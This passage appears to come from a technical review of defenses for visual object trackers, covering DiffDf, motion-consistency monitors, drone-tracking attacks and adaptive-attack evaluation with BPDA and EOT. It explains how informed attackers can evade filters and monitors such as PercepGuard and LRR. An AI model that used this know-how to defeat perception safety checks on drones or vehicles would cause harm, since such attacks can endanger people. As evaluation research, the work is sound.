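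The paper's operation counts raise further doubts. The tracker needs 59.6 billion operations per frame and the attack generator 32.7 billion, and both ran at about 3.6 trillion operations per second. DiffDf adds 248 billion operations per frame, which would take 69 milliseconds at the same rate and slow the defended tracker to about 12 frames per second.

Finishing 248 billion operations in 3.8 milliseconds requires about 65 trillion per second, but the card used for training, an RTX 3090 Ti, peaks at about 40 trillion at standard precision. Lower-precision arithmetic could explain the difference, as could a defense that doesn't run on every frame or a timer that stopped before the graphics card had finished. Without more detail, the speed of DiffDf is less certain than its accuracy under CSA.

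### Diffusion compared with a single pass

If DiffDf takes only one or two steps, it differs little from an ordinary filter that cleans the image in a single pass. Xu and colleagues did not train their U-Net on the same image pairs without the added noise, so their results do not show whether the diffusion process helps.

*Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (Chen and Lu, 2025) makes a related comparison for image classifiers, testing DiffPure and other diffusion methods against DISCO and the paper's own filter, MAEP. During training, MAEP receives an attacked image with half of its patches hidden and learns to clean the visible patches and fill in the hidden ones. In use, it processes the whole image.

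On ImageNet, pictures purified with MAEP matched the originals more closely than those purified with DiffPure. MAEP had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a score that rises as pixel errors shrink, of 34.8 decibels, and DiffPure had 25.5. On a 255-level pixel scale, these scores correspond to typical errors of about 4.6 levels for MAEP and 13.5 for DiffPure. DiffPure's changes were therefore larger than the 4-level perturbations used in the ImageNet tests. On SSIM, where 1 means identical, MAEP scored 0.93 and DiffPure 0.73. Three of the four other diffusion methods scored lower than DiffPure on both measures, and the fourth was about equal to it.

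Classifier performance did not depend only on image quality, as Liao and colleagues had also found. The table lists accuracy in percent, first on clean images and then under AutoAttack. The perturbation limit was 8 levels on the two CIFAR datasets and 4 on ImageNet. Chen and Lu took DiffPure's ImageNet scores from earlier work.

| Purifier | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 / 0 | 81.7 / 0 | 80.9 / 0 |
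| DiffPure | 88.2 / 87.3 | 62.0 / 61.2 | 70.0 / 67.1 |
| DISCO | 89.3 / 85.3 | 69.8 / 76.9 | 77.5 / 70.4 |
| MAEP | 92.3 / 88.7 | 73.7 / 76.2 | 78.0 / 73.9 |

On CIFAR10, DiffPure was competitive, and under PGD it slightly outperformed MAEP (87.1% vs. 86.2%). On the other two datasets, both single-pass filters outperformed it on clean and attacked images. This suggests that fine detail matters more when there are many similar categories to distinguish. Tracking is similarly difficult when another object resembles the target, and the tracker also needs sharp edges to place its box.

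DISCO and MAEP did better on attacked CIFAR100 images than on clean ones, much as LRR did on OTB100 under the CSA and SPARK attacks. Chen and Lu suggest that such filters mainly learn to turn attacked images into clean ones.

Diffusion purifiers were also more sensitive to color than MAEP. When Chen and Lu changed the color style of ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell about twice as much with the diffusion methods. They argue that a diffusion model makes unusual images look more like the pictures it was trained on, whereas classifiers usually train on images with altered colors and learn to tolerate them. Nie and colleagues had already listed sensitivity to color as a limitation of DiffPure. Sunsets, street lamps and badly adjusted cameras all change the colors in a video, so this weakness could matter for a tracker even without an attack.

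The evidence is less clear for images unlike the training data. DiffPure's accuracy on attacked CIFAR10 images was 89.5% with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR10 and 69.0% with one trained on CIFAR100. DISCO, also trained on CIFAR100, scored 87.4%. Chen and Lu conclude that diffusion purifiers transfer poorly. However, DiffPure's accuracy on clean images rose to 94.5% with the CIFAR100 model, almost the same as with no defense. Adding too little noise would also produce high clean accuracy and weak protection, so the settings may be partly responsible.

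All these classifier tests used attacks computed without the defense. In that setting, DiffPure's main advantage is that it trains without attacked images, so it should depend less on guessing the attack correctly. DiffDf lacks this advantage because it is trained on examples from CSA and the IoU Attack. Training its U-Net only on clean video frames would show how much protection the diffusion process provides without attacked examples.

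### Combining several conventional denoisers

*Towards adversarial defense with multi-stage information fusion for visual tracking* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents MIFD, a later defense by the five researchers who developed DiffDf. MIFD is built around conventional denoising methods, and the abstract lists three components. Wavelet restoration separates an image into coarse and fine layers so that a filter can correct them differently. Low-pass filtering reduces rapid changes from pixel to pixel. Non-local means replaces each pixel with an average of pixels whose surroundings look similar, even if they are far apart. Xie and colleagues' denoising blocks do something similar with features.

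Each denoising method damages the image differently. A low-pass filter blurs edges, while non-local means preserves them better but can erase a marking that appears only once. MIFD therefore adjusts the weight of each denoised result in a step called residual fusion, which is meant to balance removing noise against recovering detail.

Gao and colleagues report that MIFD significantly restored tracking performance under most of the black-box and white-box attacks they tried on six benchmarks. The abstract does not name the benchmarks or give scores, clean accuracy or speed. MIFD could be slow, because non-local means compares the area around each pixel with many other areas.

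## Checking whether the predicted motion is plausible

LRR uses earlier frames to repair the image before it reaches the tracker. Earlier frames can also help after the tracker has run, by showing whether the predicted box is plausible. A person who was at the left edge of the picture a thirtieth of a second ago can't be at the right edge now. This check doesn't change the image or the tracker, and it doesn't depend on how an attacker produced the wrong box. However, it only flags an implausible box and may not help find the object.

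### The motion prior inside the tracker

Siamese trackers already make a simple assumption about motion through the cosine window, which favors positions near the last predicted box. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *STA*, an early paper on attacking these trackers, give the final score of a position as

$$\hat s=(1-c)\,s+c\left[\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos\frac{2\pi d}{M-1}\right]$$

Here $s$ is the similarity score, $d$ the distance from the center, $M$ the width of the score map and $c$ the weight of the window. The part in brackets is 1 at the center and 0 at the edge.

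Without the window, any similar object or patch of noise could distract the tracker. But Wu and colleagues also count it as a weakness, because it favors the wrong place once the prediction has drifted. Background at the center beats an object at distance $d$ if the object's lead in similarity is smaller than

$$\frac{c}{2(1-c)}\left[1-\cos\frac{2\pi d}{M-1}\right]$$

Suppose the map is 17 positions wide and $c$ is 0.3. An object two positions from the center needs a lead of 0.06, but if drift has left it six positions away, it needs a lead of 0.37.

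An unattacked object usually scores high enough to stay on top after the window lowers scores far from the previous center. In rendered scenes with a car and a rabbit, the objects' peak scores were about 0.8 and 0.5, and they remained the highest after the window was applied. An attack on the objects' surface patterns reduced the peaks to 0.32 and 0.075, which were still the highest scores before the window was applied but not after. The tracker then picks a position closer to the previous center, which leaves the object even farther from the center in the next frame. Gradient subtraction has a similar weakness because it also relies on the previous box.

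### How a consistency check works

After the cosine window has influenced which box the tracker chooses, a consistency check can still reject that box. The check stores the box's position, width and height over several frames and uses them to calculate how fast the box is moving and how its size and shape are changing. It raises an alarm if the object could not plausibly move or change that way.

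Limits on plausible motion can come from rules or from data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes both kinds, mainly for object detectors. One rule treats flickering as an error, because a real object does not keep appearing and disappearing in successive frames. For objects in repetitive motion, such as parts on a production line, a learned monitor estimates how likely a box is to be at a given place and time and discards unlikely boxes.

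*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduced PercepGuard, which uses a recurrent network trained to classify an object from only the shape and movement of its bounding box. A person's box, for example, is usually narrower than a car's and moves more slowly. If the network's classification disagrees with the object detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. It needs only about five frames, or a sixth of a second at 30 frames per second. On driving video, it caught at least 99.6% of attacks that made the detector label a car as a person, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. These attacks were not designed to evade PercepGuard.

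Single-object trackers are harder to check because they can follow anything, and speed limits suited to a pedestrian would reject a bird. Camera motion also makes checking harder, since even a stationary object crosses the picture quickly when the camera turns. Man and colleagues tried giving PercepGuard the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed. On unattacked video from a driving simulator, the false-alarm rate was about 8% with or without this information.

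### Sudden jumps and slow drift

Suppose a stationary camera records at 30 frames per second, and a person half a meter wide appears 60 pixels wide in the image. A fast run of 7.5 meters per second moves the predicted box 30 pixels per frame, so the check raises an alarm above that speed. If an attack moves the box 80 pixels sideways in one frame, the implied speed is 20 meters per second, and the check flags it.

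A drift of 6 pixels per frame implies a speed of 1.5 meters per second, an ordinary walking pace, so it passes the check. But it can move the search region off a motionless person in less than a second. A threshold below 6 pixels would catch the drift but would also trigger an alarm whenever the person walked.

Checks on box size have the same weakness. If a person 10 meters from the camera walks directly away at 1.5 meters per second, the distance doubles in just under seven seconds and the width of the box halves. A check that uses only boxes cannot distinguish this from an attack that shrinks the box at the same rate.

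*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack on self-driving cars that only slightly alters the boxes around objects. PercepGuard looks for boxes that behave like the wrong kind of object, but a slightly displaced car still behaves like a car. PercepGuard flagged just 4 of 400 attacked scenes (1%), which is below its false-alarm rate on ordinary driving video.

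### Comparing the box with an independent position

Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) point out that an attack can also make false motion look natural, for instance by making a car that is driving straight appear to change lanes. Their defense, *VOGUES*, therefore uses separate networks to find an object's parts, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers. It draws a box around the parts and compares it with the tracker's box. If the two boxes' IoU is below 0.5, or if either box has no counterpart, VOGUES raises an alarm. Another network checks whether the parts move naturally over time.

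VOGUES can catch slow drift because it measures the total error instead of the change since the last frame. Shifting a box of width $w$ sideways by $s$ reduces its IoU with the original box to $(w-s)/(w+s)$, which falls below 0.5 once the shift exceeds a third of the width. For the 60-pixel person, a drift of 6 pixels per frame would trigger the alarm in the fourth frame, provided the attack did not also cause errors in the networks that find the parts.

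In digital tests with the tracker DaSiamRPN, VOGUES detected 99.5% of attacks involving pedestrians and all of those involving vehicles. Its false-alarm rate was 1.8% for driving and 3.0% for surveillance, and it ran at 23 frames per second on a laptop. However, these tests were easy because Muller and colleagues simulated a hijacked tracker by moving its box 200 pixels and simulated CSA by removing every box. The results are therefore little evidence of how well VOGUES detects small errors. In real scenes, it detected all 16 hijackings that involved pedestrians and 30 of 33 that involved vehicles. VOGUES works only for objects whose parts it has learned to recognize, so it could not be used with a tracker that follows arbitrary objects.

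### Tests on drones that follow a person

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested three checks against a physical attack on drones. The person being followed holds up an umbrella with a printed pattern, and the tracker's box shrinks onto part of it. The drone tries to keep the box at its original size, so it flies closer.

PercepGuard and VOGUES were tested on MixFormer, a transformer tracker, and three versions of SiamRPN built on different networks. PercepGuard raised an alarm whenever the boxes from the last ten frames did not look like a pedestrian's. Xie and colleagues adapted VOGUES to single-object tracking and trained their own version of its motion network, because the original was not public.

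They also tried a version of the attack designed to keep the boxes consistent over time, which is a harder test than the others in this section. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm, in percent.

| Check and situation | MixFormer | SiamRPN, AlexNet | SiamRPN, ResNet | SiamRPN, MobileNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard, no attack | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| PercepGuard, basic attack | 78.0 | 41.2 | 55.2 | 68.2 | 60.7 |
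| PercepGuard, consistent attack | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| VOGUES, no attack | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| VOGUES, harmless umbrella | 51.6 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 65.1 | 66.3 |
| VOGUES, basic attack | 93.7 | 89.3 | 91.4 | 80.8 | 88.8 |
| VOGUES, consistent attack | 32.4 | 77.9 | 54.4 | 44.8 | 52.4 |

VOGUES seems to detect the basic attack better than PercepGuard, but it also raised an alarm for two thirds of the harmless umbrellas. Much of its 88.8% detection rate may therefore come from the umbrella hiding the person's body, which happens with or without an attack. With every tracker except the AlexNet version of SiamRPN, VOGUES raised fewer alarms for the consistent attack than for a harmless umbrella. With those trackers, an alarm raised while an umbrella is open would not be evidence of a consistent attack.

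PercepGuard distinguished the basic attack from normal tracking much more clearly, but it almost never detected the consistent attack. Xie and colleagues do not report PercepGuard's false-alarm rate for a harmless umbrella.

The third check, VisionGuard, predicts the drone's own velocity and raises an alarm when the measured velocity differs too much. In a simulator, it missed the attack at every threshold tried, including some at which normal tracking set off the alarm. The test used only one attacked flight and one normal flight, each about 13 seconds long. Xie and colleagues explain that VisionGuard relies on attacks having uneven effects from frame to frame, as they often do on object detectors. Trackers assume the target stays near its last box and search there, which smooths their output and removes some of the jumps that a later check would look for.

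The tests of PercepGuard, VOGUES and VisionGuard do not include RTAA or SPARK. One could run a box check on OTB100 videos under both attacks and record how far the box had moved from the object before the first alarm. This would show whether such checks help against small pixel changes.

### When the camera is the problem

A tracker can also lose its object when someone disturbs the camera. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that uses sound to disturb the gimbal, the motorized mount that steadies a drone's camera. The view swings, and the tracker may switch to a nearby object. The tracker's confidence stays about the same, so low confidence would not reliably reveal the attack.

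One possible check estimates the camera's motion from the images and compares it with the gyroscope's readings. The two normally agree, but this attack makes them differ. The check needs no extra hardware, although an attacker might be able to fool both measurements. Li and colleagues consider it promising but give no detection rate. They are less hopeful about predicting the gyroscope's readings from a model of the drone's motion, because friction and complex controllers make a gimbal hard to model.

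Correcting for camera motion inside the tracker gave little protection. In simulations with two gimbals, Li and colleagues compared SORT, a simple multi-object tracker, with UCMCTrack, which makes this correction. With UCMCTrack, the share of trials in which the tracker either switched objects or lost its target fell from 94.4% to 92.6% with one gimbal and from 96.3% to 87.0% with the other. But the share counting only switches rose from 59.3% to 68.5% with the first gimbal and from 55.6% to 61.1% with the second. A switch may be worse than a loss, because the drone then follows the wrong person.

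Raising the frame rate from 30 to 60 frames per second made the attack less effective, because the view moves less between frames. It also halves the time available for processing each frame, which makes slow defenses such as LRR even harder to use.

### After an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to hold the last trusted box, or to keep moving it at its last trusted speed. This works only briefly, because a person who starts walking will soon leave a stationary search region. If the tracker has drifted slowly, the last box that passed the check may already be wrong.

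The tracker can instead search again, comparing the template with a larger part of the image. That takes longer and brings in more objects that resemble the target, and the perturbation may still be present. A second sensor, such as a thermal camera or lidar, can supply an independent position if the system has one and the attack has not affected it too. For drones, Li and colleagues suggest hovering, landing, or limiting the gimbal's speed, the last of which reduced the attack's success. They warn that such measures may make normal tracking worse.

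False alarms limit how drastic the response to an alarm can be. If the 3.7% average for VOGUES on normal video counts individual frames, a camera recording 30 frames per second would trigger about one false alarm per second. PercepGuard's 0.7% would mean about one every five seconds. A drone that stopped each time would struggle to follow anyone. Waiting for several alarms in a row would prevent many unnecessary stops, but it would give a real attack more time to move the box.

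## What happens when the attacker knows the defense

FlyTrap designed its consistent attack with knowledge of what PercepGuard checks, and the attack cut PercepGuard's average alarm rate from 60.7% to 2.8%. Most tests of tracker defenses don't include an attacker who knows the defense, although attackers could study the public code for LRR and gradient subtraction.

### Why an attack that ignores the defense proves little

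Putting a filter $D$ in front of a tracker $f$ creates a new system, $f(z,D(x))$. A perturbation computed on $f$ alone is a transfer attack on this system, because it was made for a different network. Transfer attacks often do poorly even against undefended trackers. Jia and colleagues computed perturbations on SiamRPN++ and tested them on other undefended trackers. The table compares the resulting success scores on OTB100 with those under perturbations computed on each tracker itself.

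| Undefended tracker | Clean | Perturbation made for SiamRPN++ | Perturbation made for this tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-MDNet | 0.643 | 0.516 | 0.131 |
| DiMP | 0.686 | 0.532 | 0.064 |
| TransT | 0.690 | 0.577 | 0.164 |

TransT keeps 84% of its clean score under the perturbation borrowed from another tracker, but only 24% under one made for TransT itself. A filter could make a tracker look robust in the same way, just by making the combined system different from the tracker the attacker studied. A good score in a non-adaptive test could therefore mean either that the filter removed the perturbation or that it changed which perturbations the system is vulnerable to.

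The LRR results show a hint of this problem. On OTB100, the IoU Attack was the least harmful of the four attacks against the undefended ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++, but the most harmful once LRR was added. The order also reversed on VOT2019, though not on UAV123. The IoU Attack needs only the tracker's boxes, while the other three attacks use its weights, which should give them an advantage. That advantage shrinks if the tracker is only part of the system, as it is when LRR is added.

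Non-adaptive tests are still useful, but only for ruling defenses out. Many attackers will run released code without changing it, and a defense that fails against them is not worth installing.

### Gradient masking and two ways around it

Many image-classifier defenses have failed against attackers who knew how the defenses worked. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses accepted at the same machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless for finding harmful perturbations but does not remove them. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

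They also listed symptoms of gradient masking: one-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones, black-box attacks do more damage than white-box ones, or accuracy stays above zero however large the permitted perturbation. An attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace the whole image, so if the attack still fails, its search method must be poor.

Some filters mask gradients because they contain a step with no useful derivative. For example, a filter might round each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the derivative is zero nearly everywhere and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. JPEG compression has a similar rounding step.

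Athalye and colleagues get past such steps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real filter forward but, when computing the gradient, replaces it with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the filter's output looks much like its input, the replacement can simply be the identity, which passes the image through unchanged:

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(D(x))\big)\;\approx\;\nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=D(x)}$$

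The attacker filters the current image, computes the tracker's gradient at the filtered version $u$, and applies that gradient to the unfiltered image. The attacker repeats this many times, and unlike in a non-adaptive attack, each new gradient depends on what got through the filter.

Other defenses are random. A filter that adds noise or picks a random size gives a different gradient on each run, and a step that works for one run may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over $K$ runs with different random choices $r_k$:

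$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\Big[L\big(f(D_r(x))\big)\Big]\;\approx\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x L\big(f(D_{r_k}(x))\big)$$

Suppose the gradient for one pixel averages $+1$ but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5. A single run gives the correct sign about 58% of the time, while the average of 100 runs gives it about 98% of the time.

In their work on tracking, Jia and colleagues cite two earlier defenses that Athalye and colleagues reduced to zero accuracy. One applies transformations without usable derivatives, and the other randomly resizes and pads the image.

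Two years later, defenders were running adaptive tests of their own, but these were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined, even though the inventors of each had attempted such tests. Most of their attacks were simple, but each was designed for one defense. They concluded that no ready-made set of attacks is enough, and that the attacker's objective should cover the whole system. By this standard, readers need to know how much effort went into an attack labeled "adaptive" before they can judge a defense by its results.

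### A blur filter against an informed attacker

A non-adaptive test can miss much of a tracker's vulnerability even when the filter doesn't mask gradients. For example, suppose the filter blurs a row of pixels with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Suppose also that raising a pixel by one level raises the tracker's loss by 4 at even positions and lowers it by 2 at odd positions.

An attacker who ignores the blur adds 10 levels at even positions and subtracts 10 at odd ones. Without the blur, this raises the loss by an average of 30 per pixel. The blur cancels the alternating pattern completely, so the loss doesn't change and the defense looks perfect in a non-adaptive test.

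An informed attacker computes the gradient through the blur. The blur spreads each pixel into its neighbors, so the attacker's gradient at each position is an average of the tracker's gradients, weighted as in the blur. At an even position this is $\tfrac14(-2)+\tfrac12(4)+\tfrac14(-2)=1$, and at an odd position it is $\tfrac14(4)+\tfrac12(-2)+\tfrac14(4)=1$. The attacker therefore adds 10 levels everywhere. The blur does not alter this uniform change, so the loss rises by an average of 10 per pixel.

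So the blur removes two thirds of the possible damage, although it appeared to remove all of it in the test. The same reasoning applies to the resizing filter that did so well in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Shrinking discards fine patterns, and an attacker who knows this can use coarse ones. Nobody has published a test of such an attack on a tracker, though it would take only a few extra lines of code because resizing is differentiable.

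### What a full test of a tracker defense would need

Because a tracker's errors carry over from frame to frame, a full test should attack the whole video. With $T$ frames, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta_t\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{t=2}^{T}L\Big(f\big(z,\,D(x_t+\delta_t)\big),\,y_t\Big),\qquad x_t=\mathrm{crop}(I_t,\,b_{t-1})$$

Here $I_t$ is the whole frame, $b_{t-1}$ the last predicted box and $y_t$ the true position. The crop depends on the last box, which depends on the previous perturbation. An attacker can therefore accept a small loss in one frame if the perturbation moves the search region to a place that helps the attack in later frames.

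Solving this exactly for hundreds of frames is impractical, and an attacker on live video doesn't have the later frames. In a workable test, the attacker would take many gradient steps per frame through the filter and tracker together, start each frame from the previous frame's perturbation, and keep pushing the box in the same direction so that the errors accumulate. The attacker would use BPDA for any operation without a useful derivative and EOT for any random operation.

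The tester would then increase the number of steps until the score stopped falling, and raise the perturbation limit until the tracker failed completely. Jia and colleagues found that larger values of both settings did more damage to undefended trackers. Repeating this test with a defense in place would reveal gradient masking if the score leveled off too early.

The attacker should also be free to choose which image to perturb. Gradient subtraction and LRR both clean only the search region, so the simplest informed attack on either is to alter only the template. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) published such an attack in *One-Shot Adversarial Attacks on Visual Tracking with Dual Attention*. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, it lowered the success score of SiamRPN++ on OTB100 by 0.444, more than CSA's 0.372. Neither defense would counter this attack, but the attacker needs access to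 the first frame.

An informed attacker could also exploit a defense that sometimes switches itself off, as Chen and colleagues suggest for LRR, by keeping each shift of the box small enough that the defense stays off.

Computation time is a weak reason for leaving these tests out. LRR takes 39 milliseconds to process a frame, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass. One RTAA step through SiamRPN++ takes about 22 milliseconds, so ten steps through both networks would take roughly 1.4 seconds per frame. Chen and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds per frame for the IoU Attack on SiamRPN++, and they ran that attack on every benchmark they used.

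### AADN against retrained attacks

AADN has the most detailed published adaptive results for a tracker defense. Wu and colleagues treated the filter and SiamRPN++ as a single network and retrained CSA's generator against it. They also report adaptive scores for DFA, which uses a trained generator too, and for the IoU Attack. Each cell below shows how much AADN raised the score over the undefended tracker, first for the standard attack and then for the adaptive version, which accounts for the filter. The OTB100 and LaSOT figures are success scores.

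| Attack and attacked image | OTB100 | EAO, VOT2018 | LaSOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA, template | 0.138 → 0.123 | 0.156 → 0.118 | 0.096 → 0.078 |
| CSA, search region | 0.212 → 0.112 | 0.085 → 0.035 | 0.179 → 0.081 |
| CSA, both | 0.235 → 0.079 | 0.067 → 0.036 | 0.169 → 0.053 |
| DFA, template | 0.145 → 0.139 | 0.149 → 0.129 | 0.108 → 0.075 |
| DFA, search region | 0.224 → 0.150 | 0.099 → 0.051 | 0.177 → 0.095 |
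| DFA, both | 0.200 → 0.069 | 0.061 → 0.041 | 0.187 → 0.064 |
| IoU Attack, search region | 0.119 → 0.128 | 0.136 → 0.205 | 0.052 → 0.098 |

On OTB100, retraining the CSA attack removed about 11% of AADN's benefit when the attack perturbed the template, 47% when it perturbed the search region and 66% when it perturbed both. Retraining DFA removed 4%, 33% and about two thirds, respectively. AADN still raised every score in the table, so it does more than mask gradients from these attacks.

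The template filter held up best, as it had in the non-adaptive tests, perhaps partly because an attacker who perturbs the template has only one image to work with for the whole video. Perturbing both images was the most effective informed attack on OTB100 and LaSOT. Wu and colleagues trained the two filters separately, so neither learned to handle perturbations that also got past the other.

When the attacker is informed, attacks must also be more common for the filter to be worth using. On OTB100, retraining CSA cut the search filter's gain in precision from 27.5 points to 14.5, which raises the share of videos that must be attacked for the filter to break even from 17% to 29%. On VOT2018, that share, measured by EAO, rises from 56% to 75%.

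The filter even appears to have increased failures when CSA perturbed the search region on VOT2018. The failure rate was 1.573 with the filter under the retrained attack, compared with 1.147 for the undefended tracker under the original attack. Wu and colleagues accept that the tracker lost more objects with the filter here and describe this as a trade-off for more accurate boxes. However, if the paper mixed up its undefended failure rates for the template and the search region, the correct baseline is 2.145, and the filter still reduced failures by about 27%. The rise in EAO from 0.069 to 0.104 supports this reading, because it would be odd if the tracker had lost the object more often.

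### An adaptive attack that did less damage

The adapted IoU Attack did less damage than the original on all three benchmarks. An attacker who knows the defense can still use the old perturbation, so a properly designed informed attack should never do worse. On LaSOT, the filtered tracker scored 0.432 both under the adapted attack and on clean video, so the attack had in effect stopped working. On VOT2018, the filtered tracker's EAO was higher under attack (0.334) than on clean video (0.245), which suggests that something else differed between those two tests.

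Wu and colleagues attribute the better scores to the IoU Attack's search rule. The attack searches for new noise only on some frames, depending on an overlap threshold, and otherwise reuses noise from earlier frames. With AADN in place, they argue, the attack kept reusing noise that had already failed. If they are right, the search rule is flawed, and an attacker who noticed would change it. The lower, non-adaptive scores are the fairer measure of AADN's resistance to this attack.

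### The iterated attack that is missing

The CSA and DFA results are also limited because both attacks use a generator, which has to learn one way of perturbing all frames and gets a single pass at each. An iterated attack fits its perturbation to each frame. RTAA, which is iterated, did far more damage than CSA to the undefended SiamRPN++ on OTB100. AADN scored 0.461 under the retrained CSA and would therefore probably score much lower against an iterated attack on the whole system.

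CSA also has no fixed limit on how much each pixel can change, and Wu and colleagues don't report the size of the retrained generator's perturbations, so these may have been stronger or weaker than the original generator's.

Wu and colleagues do not report an iterated gradient attack through both the filter and the tracker, although AADN's training already takes one such gradient step for each example. Repeating that step ten or fifty times, with clipping, would provide the missing test. AADN is differentiable and has no random steps, so the attack would need neither BPDA nor EOT.

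This test is especially important for AADN because its single-step training can end in catastrophic overfitting. In the CIFAR10 tests by Wong and colleagues, only an iterated attack exposed this problem. Nothing suggests that it happened to AADN, but the attacks used on AADN were poorly suited to detecting it.

The closest precedent from classification is the guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues, also a U-Net trained by backpropagating through a fixed network. It did very well in non-adaptive tests but failed against an iterative attack on the denoiser and classifier together.

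### Defenses with other adaptive tests, or none

In a 2026 paper on feature-regularized adversarial training, Wu and colleagues list poor performance under adaptive attack among the main faults of existing tracker defenses. They report that their method performs best in that setting. The abstract gives no scores and doesn't describe the attacks, so "best" could mean anything from slightly better than AADN's 0.461 to close to the clean score. Wu and colleagues cite the paper by Tramèr and colleagues, so they evidently knew the standard.

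Their method is easier to test because the defense lies entirely in the tracker's weights. With no filter in front, any white-box attack on the finished tracker is already adaptive. RTAA with its usual settings would be a reasonable first test. White-box attacks on the fine-tuned trackers of Chen and colleagues are also adaptive, provided that the gradients came from the fine-tuned weights.

*CMDN* (Yu, Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), from an overlapping team, describes a filter for drone trackers. Yu and colleagues report that it considerably strengthened a Siamese tracker in both adaptive and non-adaptive tests on three benchmarks, and that it transferred to trackers of other designs.

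Jia and colleagues report no adaptive test of gradient subtraction. Their experiments favored the defender because the team chose different parameter values for different attacks. An attacker could approximate the defense well with BPDA, because the defense's output stays close to its input. It changes each pixel by at most 5 levels, half the attack's usual limit.

A subtler attack would exploit the defense's reliance on the last predicted box. The attacker would move the box onto a similar object and then stop, and the defense would keep the tracker there.

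Results from classifiers give another reason for caution. Croce and colleagues tailored an attack to each of nine defenses that, like gradient subtraction, do extra computation at inference. None of the defenses made the network it was meant to protect significantly more robust, and some made it less robust.

Chen and colleagues report no adaptive test of LRR either. For CSA, they used the released generator, which was trained without LRR. LRR should be easy to attack directly, since both of its parts are neural networks with ordinary gradients. The one discrete step, choosing a word for the object, depends on the template, so it stays fixed while the attacker perturbs search regions.

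An informed attacker could also undermine LRR's use of earlier frames by adding the same perturbation to every frame. Jia and colleagues trained a universal perturbation of this kind for SiamRPN++. It lowered the success score on OTB100 from 0.695 to 0.401 and EAO on VOT2018 from 0.415 to 0.092. The attack needs no computation for individual frames, so the tracker still ran at 74.1 frames per second, compared with 75.3 normally. On OTB100, it took an average of 316 frames to make the tracker lose the object completely, whereas RTAA took 34. Nobody has reported how well LRR defends against this attack, and a new perturbation trained through LRR would be a harder test.

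Wang and colleagues do not state which network they attacked when they tested SFPT, the color-and-thermal defense. If they computed the gradients on SFPT, its low scores under PGD are adaptive results and among the more credible ones in this field. If they used the base tracker, a direct attack on SFPT would probably lower the scores further.

The available scores for DiffDf and MIFD don't show whether either defense works against an attacker who knows about it. DiffDf's scores under CSA are for perturbations aimed at the undefended tracker. MIFD's abstract mentions black-box and white-box attacks but not whether the attacker knew about the filter.

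### How diffusion purifiers fared in classification

Better evidence about diffusion purification comes from image classifiers. DiffPure kept a CIFAR10 classifier's accuracy at 89.6% under perturbations of up to 8 levels when the attacker ignored DiffPure. Nie and colleagues also attacked DiffPure and the classifier together, averaging over the random noise, and accuracy fell to about 71%.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, argued that the gradients used in such tests were too inaccurate. They computed gradients directly through a shortened version of the denoising process and combined PGD with EOT. DiffPure's accuracy against this attack was about 47%. The defense and the perturbation limit were the same for all three results.

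An accuracy of 47% is far better than the unprotected classifier's zero, so diffusion purification provides some robustness. But a tracker would have to withstand attack over hundreds of consecutive frames. *VideoPure*, a diffusion defense for video classifiers, was also tested with adaptive attacks and did better overall than other purifiers. However, classifying the action in a whole clip is a more forgiving task than locating the target in every frame.

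DiffPure seemed strong partly because computing gradients through a hundred denoising steps takes a lot of time and memory, and approximate gradients can mislead the attacker. A purifier fast enough for tracking loses this protection. If DiffDf really takes only one or two steps, an attacker could compute exact gradients through it about as easily as through AADN, using EOT to handle the noise.

### The same attack at different strengths

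Even non-adaptive results are hard to compare, because attacks with the same name can differ greatly in strength. The table shows RTAA's effect on the undefended ResNet-50 version of SiamRPN++ in two sets of tests.

| Benchmark and score | Jia and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OTB100, precision | 90.5% → 3.3% | 91.4% → 32.7% |
| UAV123, precision | 79.8% → 6.9% | 79.5% → 41.2% |
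| VOT2019, EAO | 0.287 → 0.093 | 0.277 → 0.080 |

The clean scores nearly agree, so the trackers must be almost the same. Both teams used a limit of 10 levels. The appendix to the LRR paper lists ten steps per frame, but the 2024 paper by Jia and colleagues doesn't give a number. A difference in the number of steps could explain some of the gap, since they found that more steps made the attack stronger.

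The released code is another possible cause. The script that Chen and colleagues link to was written for DaSiamRPN, and the attack has to label candidate positions and weight two losses to suit each tracker. Running it on SiamRPN++ would require changes that the appendix doesn't describe.

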